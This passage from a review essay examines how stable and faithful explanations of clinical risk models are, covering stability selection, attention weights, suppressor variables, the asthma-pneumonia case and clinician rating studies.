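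The bootstrap can exaggerate how often a noise variable would be selected. Suppose a rule keeps any variable that is significant at the 5% level, so a pure noise variable gets in 5% of the time. Every bootstrap sample carries over the chance patterns in the original sample, and redrawing adds about as much random variation again. This doubles the variance of the test statistic, so the noise variable gets in about 17% of the time, however large the dataset is. Subsampling avoids this problem because each subsample is itself a random sample from the population, only smaller. But the selection frequencies then reflect the smaller sample size, so weak predictors look less reliable than they would be in the full data.

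Wallisch and colleagues also consider how often resampling selects exactly the right set of variables. With 17 candidates there are 131,072 possible sets, so even a reliable method may rarely select the right one. A low rate is therefore a reason not to treat the published list as the only good one, but it doesn't show that the model predicts badly.

Stability selection turns inclusion frequencies into a rule. The analyst runs LASSO on many random halves of the data and keeps only the variables that it selects in more than a set share of them, π, such as 75%. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of irrelevant variables that get through is at most

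q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

where p is the number of candidates and q is the average number that LASSO selects from each half. With 100 candidates, ten selected on average and a threshold of 75%, the limit is 100 / (0.5 × 100) = 2. One assumption is that LASSO is equally likely to pick any of the irrelevant variables, which is doubtful in hospital records, where some are common, some are rare and many are correlated with real predictors.

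Stability selection also handles correlated predictors badly. If LASSO picks urea in half of the samples and creatinine in the other half, neither reaches 75%, and the rule drops both. The final model would then contain no kidney test, although every fitted model had one. Analysts can avoid this by grouping variables, using medical knowledge or the correlations, and also counting how often LASSO selects at least one variable from each group. For the kidney tests, this would be 100% of the time. Even a frequency of 100% doesn't show how large a variable's effect is.

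### A thousand networks

Yadav and Subbian trained their 1,000 LSTMs, identical except for their random starting values, to predict death and to sort patients into groups by severity of illness. They inspected the distributions of the attention weights and saw that the weights were not consistently concentrated on the same pairs of variable and time. They conclude that attention is unreliable as an interpretability tool for clinical decisions with this kind of data.

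Some of that inconsistency may be harmless. If a patient's heart rate is 110 at 14:00 and 111 at 15:00, the two readings are nearly as interchangeable as the two creatinine columns, and a network loses almost nothing by relying on one instead of the other. A record with dozens of variables and hours contains thousands of such pairs. Comparing each variable's weights hour by hour would count a shift from 14:00 to 15:00 as a disagreement, though a doctor would not. Summing the weights over blocks of several hours first would remove much of this effect. If one network still favoured heart rate and another favoured lactate, the disagreement would matter more.

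Developers can make a network's weights reproducible by fixing the random seed, the number that determines its starting values. The same code and data then generally produce the same heat map, which helps anyone checking the work. But fixing the seed only hides the instability, because another equally good seed could produce a different heat map.

### Different models or wrong weights?

Yadav and Subbian argue that inconsistent attention weights count against faithfulness, but this holds only if the networks reach their predictions in the same way. The table shows two invented networks that predict the same risk for one patient with very different attention weights. It also shows two possible results of removing each measurement from the data.

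| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on lactate | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Attention weight on creatinine | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Predicted risk | 40% | 40% |
| **If the networks work differently:** risk without lactate | 20% | 36% |
| Risk without creatinine | 36% | 20% |
| **If they work alike:** risk without lactate | 20% | 20% |
| Risk without creatinine | 36% | 36% |

If the networks work differently, each set of weights correctly ranks what its own network depends on. If they work alike, Network B's prediction depends mostly on lactate, so its weights are wrong. The weights and the original risks are the same in both cases, so comparing weights across any number of networks can't show which case is true.

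A collection of 1,000 networks would be unusually well suited to the missing test. Researchers could remove the same patient's lactate from every network's input and check whether the networks that gave it more weight also changed their predictions more. The strength of that relationship would show how well differences in the weights reflect differences in what the networks depend on.

Other evidence suggests that similar networks often work differently. For example, two neural networks' SHAP values showed only modest agreement in Thackshanaramana B's comparison. But attention weights can also vary because a network can compensate elsewhere for changes in them, as with RETAIN's α and β weights. Both causes probably contribute to the inconsistency that Yadav and Subbian found.

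Their practical advice holds up better than their argument about faithfulness. Even if every heat map were perfectly faithful to its own network, a doctor could not take a dark patch as a fact about the patient, because another equally good network might have put it somewhere else. Researchers would also be unwise to use one network's weights to suggest new risk factors. A committee auditing the one network its hospital uses is in a different position, because it only needs to know what that network does.

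### Stable for the wrong reason

Explanations that don't use attention can also change with a network's random starting values. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks to recognise each of nine diagnoses from electrocardiograms (ECGs). The ten networks for each diagnosis differed only in their starting values, and their average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The researchers then produced heat maps with 12 attribution methods that don't use attention weights. For most methods, heat maps of the same ECG from different networks had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. The lowest was 0.29, for Guided GradCAM, and the highest was 0.82, for SmoothGrad, which averages the network's gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input.

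Another experiment in the study weakens the case for preferring SmoothGrad. The researchers took a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer. A heat map that reflects what the network has learned should then no longer resemble the original. The correlation between the original and new maps fell to nearly zero for most methods, but not for SmoothGrad and two others, even when every layer was random. Part of SmoothGrad's stability therefore seems to come from the shape of the heartbeat, which is the same whichever network produces the map. The experiment used only one network, so the size of this effect for the other diagnoses is unknown.

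You can always make an explanation more stable by making it depend less on the model. The textbook list for the hypothetical sepsis model doesn't depend on the model at all, so it would show lactate and heart rate after every refit, even if the new model used neither. Stability is therefore worth measuring only for explanations that have already passed a faithfulness test.

### What averaging repairs

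A common remedy for instability is to train many models and average their predictions. For LASSO, this works well if the software averages the log-odds, because the result is then a single linear model whose coefficients are the averages of the individual models' coefficients. If half of the models give creatinine a coefficient of 0.40 and urea 0, and the other half do the reverse, both tests get 0.20 in the combined model. These averages describe the combined model exactly and will change less on refitting than the coefficients of a single LASSO model. However, the list of variables is longer, because any variable that even one of the models selected will usually have a non-zero coefficient.

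Averaging attention weights is much less safe. Suppose two networks each take two hours of data, and in both networks the hidden state for hour 1 alone would give log-odds of +2 and the state for hour 2 alone would give 0. Network A gives the two hours weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and Network B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Their log-odds are 1.6 and 0.4, which average 1.0, all from hour 1's state. The average weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which suggests that the two hours matter equally. Averaging each hour's contribution, the product of its weight and log-odds, would give the right answer here, for the same reason that contributions are a better guide than weights in a single network.

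If a hospital runs one network but displays attention weights averaged over a hundred, the displayed weights may be stable and still wrongly explain that network's score. Gandin and colleagues' correlation comes from a single network, so there is the opposite risk of treating one network's weights as typical. Showing the average with the spread would at least let readers see where the networks disagree.

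Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based regularisation for reducing individual prediction instability in clinical risk prediction models*, object to averaging neural networks because each network may use the predictors differently, which makes the combined model harder to interpret. The networks may differ in this way, but the combined model still has a single explanation, because the SHAP values of the average risk are the average of the networks' SHAP values, provided the software uses the same background data for each. The objection is stronger for a doctor who wants to follow the calculation, who would now have to follow 200 networks instead of one.

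They instead train one network with an added penalty for departing from the predictions of networks trained on bootstrap samples. The penalty reduced the average distance from the median bootstrap prediction from 5.9 to 1.9 percentage points on GUSTO-I, and from 8.8 to 5.7 on data from the Framingham study of heart disease. The AUC hardly changed. The gain on GUSTO-I may be overstated because the ordinary network was evidently unusual. Its predictions differed significantly from the bootstrap median for 87% of patients, compared with about 5% expected for a typical refit.

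Matijevic and Yau also report that the explanations remained consistent, with SHAP correlations between the stabilised network and the ordinary one of 0.894 on GUSTO-I and 0.965 on Framingham. These correlations show that the penalty left the ranking of predictors largely intact, but not that the ranking would hold in a new sample of patients. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure on several samples and compare the SHAP values of the stabilised networks with each other. The penalty acts only on predictions, which can stay almost the same while the reasons for them change, as in the example of urea and creatinine.

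## Can an explanation be right about the model and wrong about the patient?

Even an explanation that is faithful to the model and stays the same after every refit can mislead a doctor about the disease. "Age lowered this patient's score" describes a calculation, but a doctor can easily take it to mean that older people get the disease less often, which may be false even when the description of the calculation is exactly right.

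### Variables that cancel noise

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses blood pressure and age as an everyday example of this problem. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure by 20 mmHg, ageing raises it by the same amount, and the disease is equally common in younger and older people. Let x₁ be the patient's measured pressure and x₂ the normal pressure for the patient's age. Then x₁ contains both signal (the effect of the disease) and noise (the effect of age), while x₂ contains only the same noise. The table shows four equally common kinds of patient.

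| | Measured pressure (x₁) | Normal for age (x₂) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, healthy | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Younger, ill | 140 | 120 | 20 |
| Older, healthy | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Older, ill | 160 | 140 | 20 |

The measured pressure alone can't distinguish a younger patient who is ill from an older one who is healthy. Subtracting x₂ separates the ill from the healthy perfectly, so the best model is x₁ − x₂. The coefficient of x₂ is as large as that of x₁, with the opposite sign, even though half the patients have the disease at every value of x₂. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning it has no association with the outcome but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable.

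If the model used age in years instead of x₂, age would get a negative coefficient. A doctor might conclude that age protects against the disease, when the coefficient actually means that a pressure of 140 is less worrying in an older patient. An attention weight on age would be even harder to interpret, because it wouldn't show that the network was subtracting.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the problem in models that decode brain recordings. In one example, the first measurement has a correlation of 0.83 with the outcome and the second has almost none (0.04). The best combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first.

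Part of that ratio comes from the units, because the second measurement varies much less than the first. After standardisation, its coefficient is less than half as large as the first one's. A pure suppressor can never have the larger standardised coefficient in a model with only two variables, but it can when there are more. For example, if ten blood tests all contain the same noise, the best model may give each test about a tenth of the weight and subtract the noise once, which would rank the suppressor first.

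LASSO doesn't reliably remove suppressors. If we standardise everything in the blood pressure example and treat the outcome as continuous, a penalty of 0.3 sets the coefficient of x₂ to zero. But measured pressure alone can explain only half the variation in the outcome. A penalty of 0.1 keeps both variables, with coefficients of 1.07 and −0.66, and cross-validation would favour it because it predicts better.

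Haufe and colleagues also simulated recordings in which they knew where the relevant activity was. Logistic regression weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, which rose to 0.65 with a LASSO penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. All three versions gave large weights to an area with no relevant activity. They did so consistently across repeated simulations, so a stability check would not have revealed the mistake.

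### How attribution methods treat a suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the explanations that popular methods produce for a two-variable model of this kind. SHAP (including the version that accounts for correlations between inputs), LIME, integrated gradients and plain gradients all give the suppressor some importance. Counterfactual explanations, which are the smallest changes to the inputs that would reverse a decision, involve changing the suppressor as well as the informative variable.

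Removal tests don't reveal the problem either. If researchers replace x₂ with its average of 130, the younger ill patient and the older healthy one both score 10, so the model's output no longer separates them. An explanation that highlights x₂ therefore passes the test.

Haufe and colleagues (2024) consider this a flaw in both the methods and the tests. They argue that a method should give importance only to variables that are statistically associated with the outcome. That requirement is reasonable for an explanation meant to reveal something about a disease, but it is wrong for an audit, because the model does subtract x₂ and a committee checking the model needs to know that.

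The committee also needs to know why the model uses age. In the example, older and younger patients have the same average score, 10, because subtracting x₂ removes the effect of age. Without x₂, the model would rely on measured pressure, which averages 150 in the older group and 130 in the younger one, so deleting age to prevent age bias would introduce it. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about protected attributes such as sex and race. A non-zero weight may mean that the model uses the attribute to make predictions, or that it removes the attribute's influence from other variables.

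The 2013 paper proposes a correction, the activation pattern, which replaces each coefficient with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the blood pressure example, this gives 100 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the simulation, the corrected weights correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. The plain covariance between each input and the outcome did about as well, so a hospital may not need a special method and could print, next to each coefficient, how the outcome varies with that variable alone. For non-linear models, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) applies the correction to a linear approximation of the model around a single case.

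Unlike coefficients, activation patterns aren't faithful to the model. If LASSO keeps creatinine and drops urea, urea still gets a high value in the activation pattern because it rises and falls with the model's score. A hospital that wants to know what the model uses and what goes along with the disease needs both the coefficients and the activation patterns.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Most variables in a clinical model have some association with the outcome, but that doesn't make their coefficients comparable as effects. Epidemiology papers often list all the coefficients from one regression in their second table, and *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) explains why comparing them misleads readers.

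"The Table 2 Fallacy" (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) uses the example of a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, adjusted for smoking and age. It assumes that age affects smoking, and that both affect the risks of HIV infection and stroke. The coefficient for HIV then estimates the total effect of infection. The coefficient for smoking estimates only part of smoking's effect, because the model holds HIV status fixed and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. The coefficient for age leaves out age's effects through smoking and HIV.

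A variable's coefficient can leave out part of its effect on the patient's risk. In the invented model of hospital death from earlier, the coefficients are 0.04 per year of age and 0.8 per mg/dL of creatinine. Suppose ageing also raises creatinine by 0.02 mg/dL a year. Twenty more years then add 0.80 to the log-odds directly and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 through creatinine, but the coefficient for age reflects only the 0.80. If the developers added other measurements that worsen with age, that coefficient would shrink further, although ageing would be as dangerous as before.

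An unrecorded cause can also make some coefficients wrong and leave others right. Suppose unrecorded stress makes people more likely to smoke and to have a stroke. The coefficient for HIV is still right, because stress is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. The coefficient for smoking is wrong because it includes some of the effect of stress. The coefficient for age is wrong too if age also affects whether people smoke. A smoker at an age when few people smoke is then more likely to be stressed, so comparing people with the same smoking habits creates a link between age and stress.

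Epidemiologists deal with this by choosing adjustments to suit one question. *Reflection on modern methods* explains that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, says that when the aim is to estimate one effect, the other coefficients are "not worth reporting".

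LASSO chooses variables for their predictive value, so not even one coefficient has been adjusted specifically to estimate a causal effect. The choice of variables can also change on refitting, as it did with urea and creatinine. A ranked list of LASSO coefficients is therefore a worse guide to causes than the tables that Westreich and Greenland criticised, in which at least one coefficient had been adjusted for that purpose.

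### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the rest to hospital. Caruana (2017) recalls in a set of slides that neural networks were the most accurate, but the team decided they weren't safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression. They did so because another method had learned a rule from the data that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

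The rule was true of the records. Doctors considered asthma patients with pneumonia very high-risk, so they treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. Suppose their risk of death would be 20% with ordinary care but is 5% with intensive care, and other patients' risk is 10%. A model trained on the records will correctly predict 5% for asthma patients. If a hospital uses this prediction to send them home, it takes away the care that made the prediction correct. More data wouldn't help, because it would also show a 5% risk.

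The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in the network's parameters, whereas the rule-based method printed its rules. A logistic regression would probably have learned it too, as a negative coefficient that the team could find and change.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem with generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable and can include terms for some pairs of variables. These models are readable but more flexible than a regression. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, the newer model showed that chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. The researchers believe the 1990s network had learned this too, but they hadn't known because the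 rule-based method happened to produce no rules about those conditions.

Readers of the readable model noticed the asthma problem only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. Doctors have no reason to question a misleading pattern that agrees with what they expect. Even when a pattern surprises them, the model doesn't show where it came from. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes a readable network, trained on an earlier version of MIMIC, that gave patients with AIDS a lower risk of dying in intensive care. The paper warns that the network's curves don't show why it learned this, or what would happen if doctors lowered a patient's fever or blood pressure.

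Developers can edit such a model by redrawing a curve, for example by setting the contribution of asthma to zero. This makes the predictions less accurate for asthma patients who get intensive care, so whether the edit helps depends on how the hospital uses the score. If developers instead delete the variable and refit the model, it may learn the same pattern from inhaler prescriptions.

### Treatments, tests and gaps in the record

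Asthma predicted survival because of how doctors responded to it. Treatments and test orders record doctors' responses directly. Examples are the culture order in the hypothetical sepsis model and the nitroglycerin and antibiotics that Kaji and colleagues found among the inputs with the highest attention weights. Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019) give an extreme case in *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*. If doctors use a drug only when withdrawing life support, a model may learn to use the drug as a predictor of death.

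Ho and colleagues are less careful about what a doctor could do with an explanation. Their model predicts deaths in a children's intensive care unit, and one reason they give for explaining it is that a doctor who sees that blood pressure mattered could give a treatment to improve it. But a contribution from blood pressure shows only that a different reading would have changed the score, not that a drug that changed the reading would make the child safer. If the model has learned that sicker children get the drug, giving it might even raise the score.

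Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so gaps in the record are also informative, but developers have to fill them with some value. Ho and colleagues filled missing laboratory results with the last result, or with the training-data average if there was none. They set missing treatments to zero, since a drug that isn't recorded usually wasn't given. Pias, Afrose and colleagues, in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, filled gaps with the last value or a normal one. They also gave their neural networks a marker showing which values were real, and gave their simpler models the number of measurements.

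Suppose a model adds 0.9 to the log-odds if a patient's lactate has been measured, and another 0.5 for each mmol/L above 1. A patient with a normal lactate of 1 then scores 0.9 higher than an otherwise identical patient who wasn't tested. If the software combines the two inputs and displays "lactate: +0.9", the explanation is faithful to the model, but a doctor who looks up the result will find a normal lactate. If the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, the model will add 0.9 to every patient's log-odds, even though the patients are no sicker than before.

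Leaving out the marker doesn't solve the problem. If the software fills the gaps with a normal value of 1, the model can't distinguish a normal result from a missing one. The coefficient for lactate then reflects the doctors' suspicion as well as the lactate itself.

### What a reader needs to know to spot a proxy

A common reply is that a prediction model doesn't need to be causal. For example, proxies do no harm in a forecast of how much vancomycin a unit will need, as long as doctors keep working as before. On this view, explanations are mainly useful for exposing proxies, so that people can judge whether the model suits their decision. The asthma rule, though useless as medical advice, supports this view because it gave a very useful warning about the model.

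This is probably the best argument for explaining clinical models, but it relies heavily on the reader's judgment. A negative coefficient for age in the blood pressure model looks just like one for asthma in the pneumonia model, though the first is a sensible correction and the second could kill someone. Comparing the coefficients with the raw rates would help tell them apart, because asthma patients in the records did die less often, whereas the rate of disease in the blood pressure example was the same at every age.

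But raw rates can't distinguish a proxy from a cause, because culture orders and high lactate are both associated with sepsis. To tell them apart, the reader needs to know how each value gets into the record, including who orders the test, whether they order it before or after a doctor suspects sepsis, and what the hospital does for patients with an abnormal result. Haufe and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can interpret even a simple model without knowing how the variables in its training data affect each other. They add that experts may reject a sound model because a suppressor variable looks odd to them.

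A committee that includes ward staff and the hospital's data managers could find out most of this. It would also need the full list of inputs, because a proxy may rank low on average but matter a lot for a few patients.

### Testing a model with invented patients

Testers can find some dangerous behaviour more easily by giving the model an invented patient and looking at the prediction than by studying an explanation of the model. They only have to know what a sensible prediction would be, so this works even if the vendor keeps the model's internals secret.

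Pias and colleagues used this approach on models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. With guidance from doctors, they took the records of MIMIC-III patients who had survived with healthy readings and changed one or more vital signs to dangerous values. They also varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. They created 177,507 test cases and report that the models failed to detect 66% of the injuries. The table shows how often three of the models were right on cases with dangerous vital signs. The channel-wise LSTM processes each variable separately before combining them.

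| | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign changed | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several vital signs changed | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |

When all six vital signs were dangerously high, the logistic regression always predicted a lower risk than it had for the original healthy patient. Pias and colleagues attribute its poor results partly to negative coefficients, which it had for 13 of its 17 clinical variables, including temperature. A committee could have read those coefficients in advance, but might have found the one for temperature plausible, since very cold patients are in danger. The test shows that a high fever lowers the predicted risk because of the negative coefficient.

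The regression did best on the coma scale, predicting a risk of at least 30% for every severe injury. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a 1% risk for a patient with no movement response and a 58% risk for an otherwise identical patient who could move a little.

Importance rankings would not have revealed all of these failures. Glucose and temperature ranked high for the LSTM, but it responded too weakly to dangerous values of either. A variable can rank high because it matters for the ordinary patients who make up most of the data, even if the model handles the variable's extreme values badly.

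The 66% is not an estimate of how many real patients the models would miss. Two doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases. The researchers labelled the rest as deaths using published ranges for vital signs, although many real patients with such readings survive. Some of the cases are also unlikely, such as a patient who breathes far too slowly for two days while every other reading stays normal. But the models also recognised, on average, only 44% of the 12 cases of gradual deterioration that both doctors confirmed as high-risk.

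Some of the low predictions may be accurate for patients who get normal care. Nurses who find a dangerously low blood sugar correct it quickly, so the training records may contain few deaths from it. This is the asthma problem again. Such accuracy doesn't justify the low predictions in a model meant to raise an alarm, because the alarm is supposed to prompt the treatment.

The same kind of test could have exposed the asthma problem in the 1990s neural network. Someone could have added asthma to a patient's record and seen the predicted risk fall. But testers find only the problems they think to look for, and the researchers didn't suspect chest pain or heart disease until they saw the curves of a readable model.

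## What do clinicians say when they review these explanations?

People with medical knowledge noticed the asthma rule because it looked wrong to them. Many researchers collect such judgments more systematically by asking clinicians to rate explanations. The ratings are usually fairly favourable, for attention weights as well as for other methods. But they measure how plausible an explanation seems, and a clinician may approve of a highlighted measurement that had no effect on the prediction.

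### How an expert review works

In a typical review, researchers sample predictions and show the explanation for each in a form such as a heat map, a ranked list or a highlighted passage. One or more clinicians then rate each explanation, often from 1 to 5, on criteria such as its clinical relevance or how much it would help them decide what to do.

Clinicians' answers depend a good deal on how the review is set up. Reviewers may favour explanations they know come from the researchers' new method, especially if they helped to build it, so a careful study hides the source. Reviewers who see the prediction first may look for reasons to support it. An average rating of 3.8 out of 5 is hard to interpret unless the same reviewers rated something else for comparison.

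When several clinicians take part, researchers usually report how far they agreed. The plain percentage can mislead. Suppose two doctors each call 80% of heat maps sensible. If they judged independently, they would both say "sensible" for 64% of the maps and both say "not sensible" for 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

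If the doctors agreed on 75% of the maps, κ would be (0.75 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even perfect agreement would not show that an explanation is faithful, since every doctor on a panel might rate the textbook list for the hypothetical sepsis model 5 out of 5.

A low rating is just as ambiguous. Doctors who dislike the arithmetic list because it starts with a culture order are objecting to the model, which does depend on that order, as the list correctly shows. A developer who tried several attribution methods and kept the one with the best ratings could therefore end up with the one that best hides the model's faults.

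### A reason for every highlight

Clinicians know so much about how measurements relate to illness that they can find a reason for almost any highlight. If a heat map marks a normal potassium result, they can say it gave the model a baseline if it came from the first day, or showed that the kidneys were coping if it came from the third. Researchers do the same when they interpret their own maps, as Kaji and colleagues did with warfarin and lisinopril. Hospital records also consist mostly of things that staff considered worth measuring, so even a random selection will look fairly relevant.

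Researchers could measure how much of a rating comes from this by mixing in control maps, either with random highlights or from other patients, without telling the reviewers. Suppose the real maps averaged 3.8, the swapped maps 3.7 and the random ones 3.4. Most of the 3.8 would then have nothing to do with the model, and only 0.1 would depend on the map belonging to the right patient. The control maps should highlight as many measurements as the real ones, or reviewers might recognise them by their appearance.

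Beating such a control would show that reviewers respond to an explanation's content, but not that the explanation is faithful, because the textbook list would also easily beat a random one.

Another remedy is to settle what counts as good evidence before anyone sees the model's highlights. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) does this for medical coding, which assigns standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to a hospital stay. It uses a dataset that includes the text evidence for each assigned code, and measures how well a system's highlights match that evidence. This prevents people from inventing reasons afterwards, but it still measures plausibility.

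### Passages that explain a medical code

The most informative clinician comparison of attention weights and regression coefficients also comes from medical coding. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict which of 8,922 codes applied to a hospital stay from its MIMIC-III discharge summary. The network computes separate attention weights over the text for each code. Each weight applies to a short run of neighbouring words, so information from different words is mixed much less than in an LSTM.

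A physician reviewed a random sample of 100 predicted codes. For each code, he saw one snippet from each of four methods. Each snippet contained the four words the method ranked highest, plus five more words on either side. The physician marked every snippet he felt adequately explained the code, and could mark the best ones as highly informative.

| How the method chose the four words | Informative | Highly informative |
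|---|---|---|
| Largest attention weight | 46 | 22 |
| Most similar to the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Largest sum of logistic regression coefficients | 41 | 18 |
| Largest weight in a convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

The second row matters most because its method doesn't use a prediction model. It compares the words in the summary with the official description of the code, giving more weight to rare words. It would pick the same snippet whichever network had made the prediction, even if that network had ignored those words. The physician still approved its snippets about as often as those chosen by attention. It's unclear from the paper whether the first column includes the second. If it doesn't, the two methods tie at 68 codes each.

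Mullenbach and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the description method, because they left out cases in which no words in the summary matched the description. This happens for about 12% of all pairs of summaries and codes. If the sample had included such cases at that rate and counted them as failures, the method's 48 would have fallen to about 42. Attention would then have been slightly ahead, but the description method, which uses no model, would still have done about as well as the regression.

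Of the explanations in the table, the regression's snippets come closest to being exact, because each was chosen by its four words' total contribution to the score. The physician approved them for five fewer codes than attention's snippets, a gap too small to show that attention's are better. Even if he had approved the attention snippet for every code where he approved the regression's, plus five more, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.06.

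The regression was also much worse than the attention network at predicting the codes (F1 of 0.27 against 0.54). Its snippets may have seemed less convincing because it relied on poorer evidence, which a faithful explanation should reveal. The ratings can't separate the quality of the model from the quality of the explanation. They also come from a single physician, and the paper doesn't mention hiding which method produced each snippet.

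The snippets can still be useful for coding. Someone checking a code wants to find the sentence in the record that justifies it, and how the software found that sentence doesn't change whether it justifies the code. For this purpose, plausibility matters most. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) used a similar review to choose between two ways of extracting snippets. Two groups of annotators sorted the snippets into highly informative, informative and irrelevant, and the paper concludes that attention was the more viable choice.

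Unlike a medical code, a prediction of death within seven days can't be confirmed by any sentence in the record. A doctor who sees highlighted blood pressure readings can judge whether low blood pressure is dangerous, but can't use them to confirm the prediction. Good ratings in medical coding are therefore weak evidence that attention would explain risk predictions well.

### Four clinicians and a dictionary of concepts

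Yeo and colleagues ran a more careful review of their dictionary of clinical patterns. Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, first rated 30 of the labels a language model had written for the entries. For each entry, the clinicians saw its three main variables, how strongly it was associated with death, and up to ten example patients. The language model had been given the same information.

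The clinicians' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, and nobody gave any label the lowest score. Six of the labels received a 2, meaning "partially related but misleading", from at least one clinician. A common problem was that a label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock (shock due to heart failure), when the variables weren't enough to distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

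Pairs of clinicians showed only fair agreement on individual labels (weighted kappa 0.11 to 0.47), partly because most ratings were 4 or 5, which left little variation to agree about. The clinicians were never shown a label swapped in from another entry, so the review can't show how highly they would have rated "acute kidney injury" on an entry that the language model had called something else.

The same four clinicians then compared written explanations for 50 patients, half of them at high predicted risk. A language model wrote two short texts about each patient. One drew on the five dictionary entries that mattered most for the prediction, including their labels, and the other on the 75 measurements with the highest integrated gradients scores. The clinicians saw the two texts in random order and chose the better one or called a tie. The table shows the majority verdicts and how well the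 clinicians agreed, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Question | Dictionary better | Integrated gradients better | Tie | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Which is more useful for deciding next steps? | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Which is more faithful to its source? | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

The clinicians clearly preferred the dictionary texts on the first question, but they showed almost no agreement beyond chance about individual patients, as measured by kappa. Yeo and colleagues attribute this mainly to borderline cases and to differences in how readily clinicians called ties. On the third question, one clinician called 45 ties and another called none. They add that when two clinicians both chose a side on the first question, they chose the same one 68% of the time.

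The observed agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because two clinicians would have agreed about 64% of the time even if each had ignored the patient and favoured the dictionary just as often. The panel preferred one kind of text overall, but its votes are weak evidence of which patients' explanations were good.

The clinicians answered the first two questions without being told which method each text was based on, but they may have recognised the method from the style. For example, one published dictionary text mentions "five converging critical illness patterns" and describes them in order, while its counterpart lists individual readings.

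In the third question, a "faithful" text is one that accurately reports the analysis behind it. The clinicians judged this after locking in their first two answers, when they were shown each analysis. The 42 ties suggest that the language model summarised both analyses about equally well. They are not evidence of whether either analysis was faithful to the network that predicted the deaths.

Further comparisons, judged by a second language model instead of the clinicians, suggest that the preference for the dictionary depended largely on its labels. With the labels, this judge preferred the dictionary texts to those based on integrated gradients by 33 to 15 on the first question. Without them, the score was 24 to 23. When a language model first grouped the integrated gradients measurements into concepts and described them in its own words, the judge preferred the resulting texts to the dictionary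 texts by 39 to 11. The judge's preference evidently depended most on whether the text came with well-worded medical concepts.

The writing model had also received each patient's full 48-hour table of values. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that its medical knowledge lets it write a fluent explanation from any source, whether or not that explanation reflects how the network made its prediction. An informative control would have been to give the writing model 75 randomly chosen measurements and ask the clinicians to compare that text as well.

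### Ratings with nothing to compare them with

*Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* (Zhao, Hu and Fang, 2026) describes a network that sorts rehabilitation patients with rare diseases into four risk groups. Twelve rehabilitation specialists independently rated 100 randomly chosen attention maps from the network on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Average rating | "Positive rate" |
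|---|---|---|
| Consistent with domain knowledge | 4.01 | 77% |
| Clinically relevant | 3.82 | 71% |
| Actionable | 3.54 | 62% |
| Potentially misleading | 2.31 | 24% |

These scores are moderate, and the specialists noted that some maps emphasised unexpected features without a clear clinical reason. If "positive rate" means the share of ratings above the midpoint, nearly a quarter of the ratings judged a map potentially misleading, which is a lot for a display meant to help doctors understand a risk score.

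It is hard to conclude more because the study didn't compare the maps with random or swapped ones or with another method, and the paper doesn't report any blinding. It gives an "agreement rate" of 78% for clinical relevance but doesn't define the term. If the rate is how often two specialists gave the same positive or negative verdict, kappa would be about 0.47, which is moderate.

The example map shows why a control would have helped. It has only four rows, for physiological readings, laboratory results, clinical notes and functional assessments, and one column per week. For a woman recovering from an acute episode of a muscle disease, most of the weight was on physiological readings at first and on functional assessments later. The clinicians found this intuitively reasonable, since she was unstable at first and then regained her abilities. But they might also have accepted the reverse,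 reasoning that early assessments were needed to establish what she could do and later readings to check for a relapse.

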